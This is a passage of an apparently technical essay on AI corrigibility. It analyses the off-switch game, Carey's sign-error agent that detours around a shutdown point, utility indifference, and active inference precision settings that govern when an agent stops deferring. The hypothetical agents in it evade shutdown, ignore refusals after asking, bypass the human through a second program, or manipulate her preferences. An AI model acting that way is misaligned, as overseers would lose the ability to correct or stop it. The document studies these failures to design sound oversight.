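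A hard-coded response to the shutdown order does help. If the agent's program always shuts it down when ordered, the human can ask for the safe option and then order a shutdown if the agent ignores her. She gets 1 from a correct agent and 0 from a faulty one, for an expected value of 0.9. She can do better by allowing the risky option when θ is 0. We calculate that this strategy is worth 1.45, exactly 2.5 more than she gets without the hard-coded response.

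This works only if the agent can't avoid the point where the human can order a shutdown. Carey next adds a route to the risky option that bypasses that point. The agent knows that the human occasionally slips, so the original route carries a small risk of accidental shutdown. If the agent puts that risk at 1 in 500, it expects to lose 28/500, or 0.056, by going that way. The detour has no penalty, so the faulty agent takes it, and the contribution of −2.5 returns.

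Designers could try to compensate the agent for shutting down. In the conference version of the paper, Carey (2018) gives the agent a reward of 100 for this. That is more than either version of the agent can get any other way, so the correct agent shuts itself down too, and the human gets nothing. No other fixed reward would work, because a reward below 28 leaves the faulty agent with a reason to take the detour, and one above 2 makes the correct agent shut down whatever θ is. Soares and colleagues found the same dilemma for an agent with no uncertainty about its goal.

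A more sophisticated version, called utility indifference, sets the reward for shutting down equal to whatever the agent would expect to get if it carried on. The faulty agent then loses nothing by being shut down, but its behaviour depends on trivial details. If the detour has a penalty of 0.01, the agent takes the original route and obeys the shutdown order, and the human can again expect 0.9. If the detour earns 0.01, the agent takes it, and she can no longer expect a positive result. Carey thinks a small gain is as realistic as a small loss, because the agent might find another use for the button's parts or computing resources. The same reasoning applies to an agent that could remove its own ability to shut down, or build a second agent without it.

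Designers could also continually adjust the reward to keep the agent exactly indifferent between being shut down and avoiding it. Its choice would then often be undefined. If it let the human break every tie, it would defer to her whenever its actions could affect the chance of a shutdown, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy. Carey leaves this problem unsolved.

The negative expected values depend on the numbers Carey chose. If the worst outcome were a loss of less than 29 and everything else stayed the same, the human could expect to gain even without a shutdown order. The faulty agent would disobey regardless of the size of that loss, because it never takes the loss into account.

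None of this contradicts the earlier theorems, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and Milli and colleagues, assume that the agent's beliefs about the reward are correct given its evidence, and the sign error breaks this assumption. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) similarly notes that the off-switch result covers only agents that already aim at a human's utility, and that building such an agent is a difficult open problem.

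### Misreading behaviour

An agent with the right map from θ to value still has to infer θ from what people do. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how far a person's behaviour can depart from the agent's model before the agent infers the wrong preferences. They study the models researchers use most often. In the simplest, people always choose the best action. In another, Boltzmann rationality, people are more likely to choose better actions. The error curve in the off-switch game is a special case of Boltzmann rationality with two choices.

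The model of perfect choice tolerates no errors, but Boltzmann rationality tolerates some. If the agent only needs to find the person's best course of action, it will succeed as long as she chooses the best action in each situation more often than any other. If it needs to rank all courses of action correctly, it can be wrong only about how noisy her choices are.

That tolerance is less helpful for deference than it sounds. An agent can learn exactly what the human wants even if its model has the wrong value of ε, and still use that value to decide whether to wait for her. Suppose it is 95% confident in an action and thinks she errs 10% of the time, when she really errs 1% of the time. It will act without asking, for an expected value of 0.90, when waiting would have an expected value of 0.94.

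Neither model is robust to mistakes about how much people discount the future or how their actions affect the world. For example, an agent that thinks a road leads to the beach when it leads to the hospital will wrongly infer that a driver who takes it wants to go to the beach.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even small mistakes in an agent's assumptions can lead to large errors in the reward function it infers. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all courses of action identically. If either the agent's discount rate or its beliefs about how actions affect the world are slightly wrong, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which two reward functions have very little in common.

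For example, a reward function might give 990 for entering a room and subtract 1,000 for leaving it one step later. If a person values reward at each step at 0.99 of its value one step earlier, the penalty counts as 990 when she enters, so it cancels the reward and she behaves as if the room were worthless. If her rate is 0.98, the penalty counts as only 980, so each visit gains her 10. Two very different reward functions can therefore produce the same behaviour at one rate and different behaviour at another. With larger rewards and penalties, the same happens for rates that are much closer together.

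A further theorem covers small errors in the agent's description of the behaviour itself. If behaviour changes smoothly with preferences, as it does under Boltzmann rationality, even the smallest error can lead the agent to infer a badly wrong reward function. With β = 10 in the off-switch game, a human approves an action worth 0.1 with probability 50.25% and one worth −0.1 with probability 49.75%, so an agent that is off by half a percentage point could infer the opposite of what she wants. She would lose very little in this example because she hardly cares either way, but the distance measure ignores how strong a preference is.

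These results concern guarantees, so they show that large errors are possible, not that they are typical. Skalse and Abate note that some of the worst cases disappear if the agent knows that the true reward function belongs to a restricted set, although the designers then have to specify that set correctly. A longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), cites an experiment by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but more accurate models reduced them.

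An agent might try to learn θ and the map from θ to behaviour at the same time. The same paper describes a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough for this, because it always allows bad solutions. For example, a human who refuses every proposal might dislike them all and choose well, or like them all and choose as badly as possible. Her refusals fit both explanations equally well, but the agent should obey her only if the first is true.

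### Is a broad enough prior the answer?

Designers could give every serious possibility some probability and let the evidence correct the prior. In support of this, Milli and colleagues cite a standard result that the robot's average estimate converges on the true θ if the prior gives that θ some probability. Their simulations also support using broad models. A robot whose model included irrelevant features was more obedient than one with exactly the right features, and eventually performed just as well. A robot whose model lacked relevant features was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always followed orders.

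The reply works surprisingly well against Carey's sign error. Suppose the faulty agent gives a 1% probability to its sign being wrong, and assumes that the human picks an order at random 1% of the time. She asks for the safe option. If the agent's function is right, she would give this order only by random choice, with a probability of 0.5%. If the sign is wrong and θ is 1, she would almost certainly give it. By our calculation, this single order raises the probability of a sign error to about 50%. The risky option is now worth about −11 to the agent, so it takes the safe one. Any initial probability of a sign error above about 0.5% would have been enough. If she then orders a shutdown, an initial probability of only about 1 in 50,000 is enough for the agent to obey.

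But this agent needed a hypothesis about its own reward function. Carey's original agent already gave the true θ a probability of one half, so more support over θ wouldn't have helped. Similarly, Esponda and colleagues assume that the prior covers every value of the agent's parameter, but the agent's model is still misspecified if no value describes the world correctly. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) add, in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, that when the truth lies outside the model, the usual condition on prior support no longer ensures that the posterior concentrates around even the closest available hypothesis.

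So the prior would have to cover errors in the reward function, the model of the human, the model of the world and the list of possible actions. Carey argues that this amounts to being uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact Bayesian reasoning on that scale is intractable. Real systems would need approximations, and those can have bugs too. For example, a program that stores its confidence as a 64-bit floating-point number can turn an open prior into a closed one. Starting from even odds, 13 approvals in a row from a human with a 5% error rate would round that confidence to exactly 1, and no later refusal could then lower it. Storing the logarithm of the odds avoids this bug, but a programmer would have to anticipate the problem.

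Checks on the model have the same weakness. Carey's counterexample to the test devised by Milli and colleagues is an agent that can't tell two actions apart. The human keeps ordering the better one, and the agent predicts her orders perfectly because it registers both as the same action. It passes the test, stops deferring, and then always performs the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, the agent will permanently ignore shutdown orders.

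A broad prior still helps because it protects against every error the designers thought to include. For the errors they didn't think of, Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, not on the whole prior and reward function being right. This means building deference in instead of leaving the agent to derive it from its uncertainty.

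## Do precision settings change the answer?

Carey would put deference into a small module that engineers can verify. An easier remedy would be to adjust settings that an active inference agent already has, called precisions. Four of them are relevant to deference. The agent's certainty about θ and its estimate of the human's reliability together determine when deferring stops being the better choice. The sharpness of its preferences can delay when it stops asking. Policy precision only changes how random its choices are.

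### Four meanings of precision

Limanowski, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *The Many Roles of Precision in Action*, describe how precision matters at every stage of behaviour, from making decisions to starting a movement. *How light reshapes the mind*, which models the effects of indoor lighting, treats precision as more than one quantity and distinguishes policy precision from the precision of observations. Papers often use the same letter for different precision settings, so the symbol alone doesn't identify which one is meant.

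| Setting | What it controls | In the two-outcome example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief precision | How sure the agent is about θ | p |
| Likelihood precision | How reliably the human's verdict reflects θ, according to the agent's model | 1 − ε |
| Preference precision | How much a unit of value counts against a nat of information | κ |
| Policy precision | How consistently the agent picks the policy with the lowest G | γ |

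On pragmatic value alone, the best option depends only on the agent's confidence, p, and the human's error rate, ε. The agent should defer while it is more likely than the human to be wrong. Log-odds put p and ε on the same scale. If the human errs 5% of the time, her verdict shifts the agent's log-odds by ln 19, or 2.94, which is also the log-odds of 95% confidence. Above 95%, the agent's own belief outweighs her verdict.

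Waiting beats acting by κ(1 − p − ε). Since κ is positive, its value affects the size of this advantage but not its sign. Policy precision can't change the order of the options either.

### Preference precision against curiosity

κ can change the agent's choice only by changing how pragmatic value compares with epistemic value. Sajid and colleagues note that most reinforcement learning methods have a temperature setting that weighs reward against intrinsic motivation, and that the precision of an active inference agent's priors plays a similar role. In the off-switch game, κ is the setting that does this.

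The calculations below are our own. We assume that the human errs 5% of the time and that the agent never sees how its action turned out.

At 99% confidence, waiting is worth 0.04 less than acting but provides 0.0257 nats of information. The information outweighs the loss if κ is below about 0.64. At 99.9% confidence, the loss rises to 0.049 and the information falls to 0.0026 nats, so the information outweighs the loss only if κ is below about 0.054.

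For a confident agent, the information from a verdict is roughly 2.65 nats times its remaining doubt, 1 − p, while the loss from waiting levels off at ε. Each tenfold reduction in doubt therefore requires roughly a tenfold reduction in κ to keep the agent deferring. The table shows when agents with different values of κ stop deferring. The last column gives the number of questions an agent asks if it starts at even odds and always receives approval.

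| κ | Confidence at which the agent stops deferring | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.0% | 2 |
| 1 | 98.6% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 3 |
| 0.01 | 99.98% | 3 |
| 0.001 | 99.998% | 4 |

Lowering the precision setting κ from 1 to 0.001 gives the human only two more chances to object. A low κ delays the end of deference, but only a κ of zero would prevent it, and the agent would then have no preference between helping and harming her.

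The delay is also shorter when more is at stake. κ multiplies the value at stake, so raising an action's possible values from +1 or −1 to +100 or −100 has the same effect on the agent's choice as making κ a hundred times larger. With κ = 0.05, the agent stops asking at 99.9% confidence when the action is worth +1 or −1, but at 96.6% when it is worth +100 or −100.

A low κ makes the agent willing to do more harm to get information. The answer to an evenly balanced question about θ provides 0.69 nats. With κ = 0.05, the agent would accept almost 14 units of harm to the human to get that answer, in a game where the action itself can harm her by at most one unit. A low κ also increases the harm the agent would accept to avoid being switched off. In the earlier example, the maximum rises from 0.21 units with κ = 1 to about 4.2 units with κ = 0.05.

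### If the agent can see the result

Suppose the agent can observe how good its action was for the human. At 99% confidence, acting would settle θ and provide all 0.056 nats left to learn. Waiting would provide only 0.030, since a refusal would hide the result. Epistemic value now favours acting, as pragmatic value already did, so the agent doesn't defer at any value of κ.

Lowering κ now ends deference sooner. With κ = 10, the agent stops deferring at about 94% confidence. With κ = 1, it stops at 85%, although waiting would still be worth 0.10 more to the human. With κ = 0.1, it acts to see what happens instead of asking, even at 50% confidence, where acting is worth nothing on average and waiting is worth 0.45.

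So designers who lower κ to keep an agent asking need to know what it will observe. An agent can see that an action succeeded without learning how valuable it was. Rob will learn whether the hotel accepted the booking, but might never learn whether Alice enjoyed her stay. The more feedback Rob will get about her satisfaction, the more its curiosity favors booking before asking.

### Asking is not obeying

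In the off-switch game, an agent that asks for a verdict must follow it. If the agent can instead decide whether to obey after receiving the verdict, κ has no effect on that decision.

If the agent starts out 99% sure that the action is good, a command to stop lowers that to 84%. Going ahead is then worth 0.68 on average, and stopping is worth 0. Multiplying both values by κ doesn't change which is higher, so the agent goes ahead.

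A single refusal stops this agent only if its confidence was below 95% when it asked. Pragmatic value also stops favouring waiting at 95%, because both thresholds depend on whether the agent or the human is more likely to be wrong. Lowering κ makes the agent keep asking for longer, but it still stops obeying single refusals once its confidence reaches 95%.

An observer who saw only how often such an agent asks questions could easily mistake it for a perfectly deferential one. Suppose it considers a thousand actions, is 99% confident in each and has accurate beliefs. It asks about all of them, because the answers are informative and it doesn't have to obey them. The human refuses about 59, and the agent carries out all of those anyway, including the 10 or so that the human was right to refuse.

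With κ = 1 and a confidence between 95% and 98.6%, an agent that is bound to obey submits to refusals that it considers more likely to be wrong than right, because it has no other way to learn of them. It would keep the decision for itself if it could still get the same information.

### Very sharp preferences

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) analyse the opposite extreme, where κ grows without limit, in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*. They make the probability of each preferred state proportional to the exponential of β times its reward, so their β is the κ used here. They prove that as β goes to infinity, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also maximises expected reward.

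An agent using the standard active inference scheme maximises reward when it plans one step ahead, but not further. With a recursive scheme called sophisticated inference, it can do so over any finite number of steps, because it works backwards from the end. Da Costa and colleagues compare this to someone who wants to be at the grocery store, realises they need to drive there, and concludes they should put their shoes on. Both results assume that the agent knows the reward function and how its actions change the world, and that it updates its beliefs exactly. In practice, agents using sophisticated inference usually approximate these updates, so they may fall short of the optimum.

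The agent makes only one decision in the off-switch game, so the standard scheme is enough. As κ grows, an active inference agent behaves increasingly like Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot, and if the human errs 5% of the time, it stops deferring at 95% confidence.

With more steps, the two schemes can treat the human differently. In the earlier archive example, an agent that plans fixed sequences of actions waits for the human unless κ is below about 0.4, while an agent that uses sophisticated inference bypasses her at any κ. Sharper preferences therefore make the fixed-sequence agent defer more, the opposite of their effect in the one-round game.

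Da Costa and colleagues also use a different formula for G, which replaces epistemic value with the spread of possible future states minus the ambiguity of the agent's observations. They prove that when several sequences of actions maximise reward, the agent chooses the one with the highest value of this quantity, which they describe as keeping its options open. Champion and colleagues showed that the common formulas for G are not interchangeable, so the thresholds for κ given above apply only to the version with pragmatic and epistemic value.

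The other formula can keep an agent deferring even when it is certain, but for a bad reason, which is that the human sometimes errs. Suppose the agent's model treats whether the action goes ahead as a state of the world that it observes without error. If the agent is certain that the action is good, acting has only one possible outcome. Waiting for a human who errs 5% of the time has two, which adds 0.20 nats of spread. By our calculation, the agent will always wait if κ is below about 4.

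However, this agent defers because her errors make the future less predictable, not because it values her judgement. With κ = 1, its G, where lower is better, is −1.00 for acting at once, −1.15 for waiting for her and −1.19 for letting a coin toss decide. If she never made mistakes, waiting would score no better than acting. Deference of this kind is no basis for trusting an agent with an off switch.

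### Policy precision adds noise

Policy precision, γ, matters only if the agent chooses partly at random. *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (2021) studies repeated choices between options with unknown chances of reward. The agent's preferences have a precision, λ, but it always picks the option with the lowest expected free energy. Models of human behaviour usually draw actions at random instead, and γ determines how strongly the draw favours better options.

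Excluding epistemic value, waiting is worth 0.049 less than acting for an agent that is 99.9% confident, when κ = 1 and the human errs 5% of the time. If these are its only options, the agent defers 49% of the time with γ = 1, 38% with γ = 10 and 0.7% with γ = 100.

With γ = 1, the agent asks before half of its actions because it hardly distinguishes between options with such close values, not because of what the human knows. Asking this often may make it seem more deferential than it is. Its chance of asking before all of its next ten actions is less than one in a thousand.

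The same noise affects the agent's other decisions. If switching off is also an option, the agent switches itself off 16% of the time, even though it is almost certain that its action would help. When it is 99% sure that an action is harmful, it still goes ahead without asking 16% of the time. A built-in bias towards waiting would favour only that option, whereas noise makes all the options closer to equally likely.

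Raising the precision γ makes the agent's switch from deferring to acting more abrupt, but doesn't change the confidence at which it happens. At 90% confidence, where deferring is worth 0.05 more than acting, the agent defers 51% of the time with γ = 1 and 99.3% with γ = 100. Once the agent is confident enough that acting is worth more, a high γ makes it reliably act without asking.

Randomness can also make an agent perform worse. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), a simulated forager moves between two food sources, and the precision of its policy strongly affects how long it survives. It survived the shortest time, about 539 steps on average, at a precision of 0.5. Designers may not control this setting, however. According to *How light reshapes the mind*, an agent built on the full theory infers its precision, γ, as it runs, from how much its beliefs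 about policies change when it evaluates their expected free energy.

It can be hard to tell from behaviour which setting is responsible. If the agent has nothing to learn, its choices depend only on κ multiplied by γ, so an agent with κ = 1 and γ = 100 behaves the same as one with κ = 100 and γ = 1. The two agents differ once there is something to learn, because only γ multiplies epistemic value.

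### How reliable does the human seem?

Likelihood precision has more influence on a confident agent because it changes both parts of G. In the off-switch game, zero precision corresponds to a human who chooses at random, and infinite precision to one who never errs.

If an agent is 99% confident and thinks the human errs 1% of the time, waiting and acting are worth the same. Her verdict also provides 0.041 nats of information, so the agent asks at any κ. If it thinks she errs 20% of the time, waiting is worth 0.19 less than acting and her verdict provides only 0.008 nats, so it asks only if κ is below about 0.043.

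Making the agent believe that the human is more reliable raises the confidence at which it stops deferring, but it also makes each approval more convincing. If the agent starts at even odds and believes the human errs with probability ε, one approval raises its confidence to exactly 1 − ε, where waiting and acting are worth the same. A second approval takes it past that point. On pragmatic value alone, an agent that believes the human errs once in ten thousand verdicts is therefore ready to stop asking after two approvals, the same number as one that believes she errs once in twenty.

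If she really errs once in twenty, the more trusting agent is also overconfident. After two approvals, it puts the odds that the action is good at about 100 million to 1, when the correct odds are 361 to 1. Overstating her reliability therefore gives her no more chances to object, and it makes the agent harder to correct later if it still takes her feedback into account.

An agent could instead estimate the human's reliability from experience. *How light reshapes the mind* notes that in the usual formulation, agents can estimate likelihood precision from their prediction errors. If the agent is confident about what the human wants, every refusal from the human is a prediction error, and the agent may attribute that error to the human being unreliable.

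Suppose an agent is 99% confident in each of 100 actions, and the human refuses 20. If the agent assumed that she errs 5% of the time (ε = 0.05), it should have expected about 6 refusals. If it keeps its confidence fixed and adjusts only ε, it will conclude that she errs about 19% of the time. It will then stop deferring at 81% confidence instead of 95%, and a refusal will lower its confidence from 99% to only 96%, rather than to 84%.

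But we would expect the same 20 refusals if she errs 5% of the time and one in six of the agent's proposals is bad. In that case, acting without asking is worth 0.67 per action and waiting is worth 0.78. The refusals are good evidence that the agent is overconfident, but it has used them to justify ignoring her. To avoid this, it would need a broader prior that allows for both explanations, like those discussed in connection with Carey's sign error.

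### Simulations of sharper preferences and better evidence

Two recent sets of simulations vary how sharp an agent's preferences are, although neither was designed to study deference. Torresan and colleagues compared hard preferences, which put almost all the probability on one goal, with soft preferences, which spread it over nearby states as well. A hard preference here has a high κ. They also varied goal shaping, which gives the agent a separate preference distribution for each time step and therefore a series of intermediate goals.

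The agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the bottom right corner in four moves. Only 6 of the 256 possible move sequences led there. The agents could see where they were but had to learn what their actions did. Ten agents of each of the four types played 200 rounds each.

With goal shaping, hard preferences worked best, and all ten agents that had them reached the goal in every round from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft preferences took longer to learn, and some still failed occasionally in later rounds. Without goal shaping, at least 60% of agents succeeded in most rounds, and it made little difference whether their preferences were hard or soft. Agents with soft preferences spent 15% of their time on the goal square, and those with hard preferences spent 14.2%. The maximum was 20%, because an agent can reach the goal only on the last of the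 five steps in a round.

The agents with intermediate goals performed better but explored less. They settled on one route and learned less about the effects of other moves, while agents without intermediate goals eventually found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the agents that found all six might cope better if a path were blocked. The reduced exploration came from goal shaping, not from hard preferences alone, so the experiment doesn't show that a high κ by itself stops an agent exploring.

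The simulations also show that sharp preferences can make unfamiliar plans look attractive. Torresan and colleagues measure how far a plan's predicted states are from the preferred ones, and this distance is smaller for a vague prediction than for a precise prediction of the wrong state. In a made-up example, the agent's preferences give the goal square a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. A familiar route that reaches the goal on the fourth move spends the first three on other squares, and its total distance is 13.9. An untried plan, which could lead anywhere, has a total distance of only 7.6. Softer preferences reduce this effect. In an agent that could either ask or act, the same effect might make it favour whichever option it had tried less often, regardless of what the human knew.

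Likelihood precision and preferences can also have separate effects on the same agent. Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, simulate a forager that has to manage hunger, thirst and oxygen. It dies if any of them runs too low, and drinking means going underwater, which uses up oxygen. The forager gets only noisy signals about its own body. It can respond to an urgent need by making the signal for that need more precise, or by strengthening its preference for food or water. (The paper calls likelihood precision κ, the letter used here for preference precision.)

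Normally, each signal is correct 65% of the time. When the agent focuses on one need, the signal for that need becomes 90% accurate and the other two fall to 52.5%. The original experiment used 11 layouts of food and water, with 8 random seeds for each. The agent survived for the following fractions of each 120-step episode.

| Intervention | Fraction survived |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.56 |
| Stronger preferences | 0.67 |
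| More precise signals | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.94 |

The benefit of stronger preferences alone was uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.27. The benefit seemed concentrated in difficult layouts, so Grimbly and colleagues tested this on 72 new layouts. On the 24 most difficult, stronger preferences changed survival by −0.008, indistinguishable from zero. Across all 72, each intervention improved survival on average, and using both improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

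Better evidence and stronger preferences are therefore not interchangeable, at least in this task. The forager also has a fixed budget for precision. If a robot similarly had to divide its attention between its own sensors and a human's verdicts, focusing on its task could make it treat the human as less reliable. If it came to assume an error rate of 15% instead of the true 5%, it would stop deferring at 85% confidence instead of 95%. In a variant on six layouts, the forager survived longer even when its assumptions about the signals changed but their actual accuracy did not, so a belief about reliability can affect behaviour by itself.

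Neither set of simulations includes a human who can approve or refuse the agent's actions, or a hidden state that represents what someone else wants. Grimbly and colleagues fix policy precision at 1, and Torresan and colleagues' agents always take the action with the highest total probability. These experiments therefore don't test the thresholds for κ or the difference between asking and obeying.

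Grimbly and colleagues found that preferences can affect what an agent learns even when they are not part of its learning rule. With stronger preferences, the forager experienced a narrower range of bodily states. Its model of those states was slightly better, but it learned little about the others. Similarly, an agent that has stopped asking may keep learning about the actions it usually takes, while its beliefs about what the human would have refused stay as they were when it last asked.

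## What could keep an agent deferring after it has learned?

Adjusting an agent's precisions doesn't give it a lasting reason to defer, because the agent still waits only while it is more likely than the human to be wrong. Designers who want deference to last can try to keep the agent uncertain, or they can give it a reason to wait that doesn't depend on uncertainty. The calculations below are our own unless we name a source.

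### Preferences that keep changing

An agent can keep deferring if the human's preferences change often enough, because it never stays certain of them. Suppose her preference in the two-outcome example reverses between rounds with probability r, below one half, and only she knows when this happens. Even an agent that was certain in the last round can be only 1 − r confident before her next verdict. Its chance of being wrong is at least r, so it defers in every round if r is larger than her error rate, ε. If she errs 5% of the time, an r of 0.10 is enough to keep it deferring, but 0.02 is not.

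With a smaller r, the agent still defers occasionally. Its doubt grows while it acts without asking, and it asks again once its confidence falls below 95%. The table shows how often it asks if it considers only pragmatic value and she approves every time.

| Chance of a reversal per round (r) | Upper limit on confidence before a verdict | How often the agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | Every round |
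| 0.02 | 98% | Every 3rd round |
| 0.01 | 99% | Every 5th round |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | Every 50th round |

In the last case, a change of mind just after an approval could go unnoticed for 49 rounds.

The human's verdict largely resolves this uncertainty, but the uncertainty then returns, so the agent has a reason to keep asking. It would have no reason to ask if nothing could resolve the uncertainty, as Yudkowsky's side of the debate pointed out. The uncertainty also gives the agent a reason to obey. When r is 0.10, a refusal lowers the agent's confidence from at most 90% to at most 32%, so the agent would stop even if it were free to ignore her.

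Other sources of information also go out of date. The archive in the earlier example had an error rate of 1%, which made it better than asking her. If it records what she wanted last round and r is 0.10, its error rate for this round is 10.8%, about twice hers. If r is 0.02, the error rate is only 3%, so the agent would still bypass her.

Whether people's preferences change fast enough to keep an agent deferring depends on the kind of preference. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people have several layers of preferences, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. Hunger and arousal alter what people want from moment to moment, while values are relatively persistent and change mainly between generations and stages of life. A household robot might therefore always have a reason to ask what its owner wants for dinner, but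 soon have little reason to ask how much she values her privacy. It can also stop asking about preferences that change predictably, such as wanting coffee every morning and tea every evening, once it has learned the pattern.

The same evidence suggests that people's verdicts are less reliable than the model assumes. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, though the two are equivalent. If wording can change a verdict, the verdict is weaker evidence of what the person wants, so ε is higher. Unstable preferences can therefore raise both r and ε, and deference lasts only if r stays greater than ε.

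An agent may also be able to influence r. Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems already help shape what people want, citing YouTube recommendations that turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend. An agent that is 90% confident expects 0.85 from waiting, and one that is 98% confident expects 0.96 from acting. An agent would therefore gain by making the human's tastes more predictable, unless this counts as harm under its preferences.

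Changing preferences also give the agent little reason to accept permanent shutdown. Suppose the human correctly tells the agent that its action is bad. With r at 0.10, the agent expects a 45% chance that she will want the action ten rounds later, so it has a good reason to skip this round but also a reason to stay available. Changing preferences therefore preserve the original, uncertainty-based reason to defer, but mainly for single actions whose value often changes.

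### Making the agent less sure than its evidence

If human preferences are too stable to keep the agent uncertain, designers could make it act as if it knew less than it does, for example by capping its confidence. With a cap of 94%, it would always wait for the decision of a human who errs 5% of the time. It would also obey her, because a single refusal would lower its confidence to 45%.

Of the two 99% confident agents we compared earlier, the well-calibrated one would produce 0.04 less per action under the cap, while the overconfident one would produce 0.15 more. If designers can't tell these two types apart, the cap is worthwhile on average when more than about 21% of agents are overconfident.

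The cap works only if the agent's estimate of the human's error rate stays low. The earlier agent, which attributed its surprises to human error, would stop deferring at 81% confidence, well below the cap. The cap also doesn't address the objection from fully updated deference. If the agent's chance of identifying the correct function were limited to 94%, the value of staying on to learn would fall only from 95 to 94, still well above the 60 for shutting down.

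Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine a similar idea in "The Off-Switch Game". A designer builds a robot for a customer the robot hasn't met. The designer knows how preferences vary across customers, and each customer will give the robot a noisy estimate of how much she values an action it could take. The designer could make the robot more willing to wait by having it treat the customer's estimate as noisier than it really is.

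In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched that of a correct Bayesian update. More uncertainty gave the robot a stronger incentive to wait, but beyond a certain point it also reduced the value the robot produced. The loss was sharper when the robot had more actions to choose from. The researchers infer that it will probably be harder to create incentives for oversight as an AI's decisions become more complex.

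The number of options matters because vetoing a bad proposal doesn't tell the robot which action is good. Suppose exactly one of the robot's possible actions is good, its evidence identifies that action 90% of the time, and the human never errs. Proposing its best guess is then worth 0.9. If it ignored its evidence and proposed an action at random, the value would fall to 0.5 with two actions and 0.1 with ten. Capping the robot's confidence is less drastic, but it can still hide differences between good options. With a cap of 94%, hotels that Rob thinks Alice is 99%, 97% and 95% likely to like would all count as 94%. Shrinking the log-odds by a constant factor would at least keep them in order.

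Designers could also make the agent forget. Suppose it starts at even odds, keeps a fraction λ of its log-odds from each round to the next, and always receives approval. An agent stops deferring when its own belief outweighs one verdict, so it defers in every round only if it never carries over more than one verdict's worth of evidence. This requires λ to be at most one half, whatever the human's error rate. If the agent forgets more slowly, it defers only intermittently. With λ at 0.9 and a 5% error rate, it asks every seventh round.

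Forgetting refusals can be dangerous. With λ at one half, a refusal lowers the agent's confidence from 50% to 5%, but by the next round it has risen to 19%. Proposing the action again then has an expected value of 0.14, so the agent proposes it, and keeps doing so after further refusals. If the action is bad, there is a 40% chance that the human will approve it by mistake at least once in ten rounds. An agent that plans ahead would also have a reason to keep notes, because the information it is about to lose could improve its later decisions.

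Capping an agent's confidence or making it forget evidence lets it keep deferring because it is uncertain, but the uncertainty comes from the designers rather than from the agent's evidence. This is reasonable if the designers know that such agents tend to be overconfident. Otherwise, they are making the agent's beliefs less accurate to keep control of it.

### When people can't choose

Designers could also try to make the human look more reliable. Benavoli and colleagues argue that the usual way of collecting preferences makes people seem more error-prone than they are. Developers of language models often show people two answers and require them to pick the better one. Someone who finds the two incomparable may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A system that assumes she has a single ranking will count the switch as an error.

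Suppose Alice can't rank a cheap, noisy hotel against an expensive, quiet one. If a fifth of Rob's questions are like this and she answers them by tossing a coin, a 5% error rate on the other questions would look like 14% overall. Rob would then stop deferring at 86% confidence instead of 95%.

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they can't compare two options, and representing their preferences with several utility functions instead of one. They prove that deferring to a rational human is then never worse than the alternatives, even for a robot with no uncertainty. But if the human makes real mistakes and the robot is certain, deferring is always worse. Incomplete preferences therefore remove a misleading reason to stop deferring but don't add a reason to continue. The robot also can't choose between incomparable options, so it takes no action in those cases. Because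 several utility functions are harder to learn than one, Benavoli and colleagues expect such a robot to defer more often.

### A habit of waiting

Active inference offers a way to favour waiting without making the agent uncertain. An agent can have a prior over its policies, similar to a habit, and choose each policy with a probability proportional to

prior × e^(−γG)

where γ is policy precision and G is expected free energy.

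Suppose an agent is 99.9% confident, and the human errs 5% of the time. With κ = 1 and epistemic value left out, waiting is worth 0.049 less than acting. If γ is 100, the prior must favour waiting by about 134 to 1 for the agent to be equally likely to wait or act, and by about 13,300 to 1 for it to wait 99% of the time. If the stakes are ten times as high, the prior odds needed to make waiting and acting equally likely rise to about 2 × 10²¹ to 1.

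Unlike doubt, this bias doesn't disappear as the agent learns. The loss from waiting never exceeds κε times the stakes, so a strong enough prior can keep the agent waiting however confident it becomes. But the designers must know in advance how high the stakes can get and how large γ can become, and the limit on γ is difficult to know if the agent adjusts γ as it runs. In this example, an agent with prior odds of 100 to 1 for waiting would favour waiting while γ is below about 94, and acting above that.

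A habit of waiting can also lead the agent to propose actions that it knows are harmful. If it is certain that an action is bad, switching off is best, but waiting is only 0.05 worse because the human will probably refuse. With γ at 100 and a prior that favours waiting over each alternative by 134 to 1, the agent proposes the action almost half the time. She will mistakenly approve one in 20 of these proposals.

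This deference doesn't depend on uncertainty, or on how good the human's judgement is. With a strong enough prior, the agent would wait even for someone who decided by tossing a coin. The prior also has to cover every way of bypassing the human. For example, an agent that only has a habit of asking before it books hotels could still write a second program that books them without asking.

### Writing deference into the agent's preferences

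Designers could instead give the agent a preference against bypassing the human. The preference distribution C would then cover both how good the result is for her and whether she got to decide. If bypassing her lowers an outcome's log-probability under C by b nats, an agent that is certain what she wants waits when b is greater than κε times the stakes, where ε is her error rate. When κ = 1 and she errs 5% of the time, the penalty must exceed 0.05 nats for stakes of 1 and 50 nats for stakes of 1,000.

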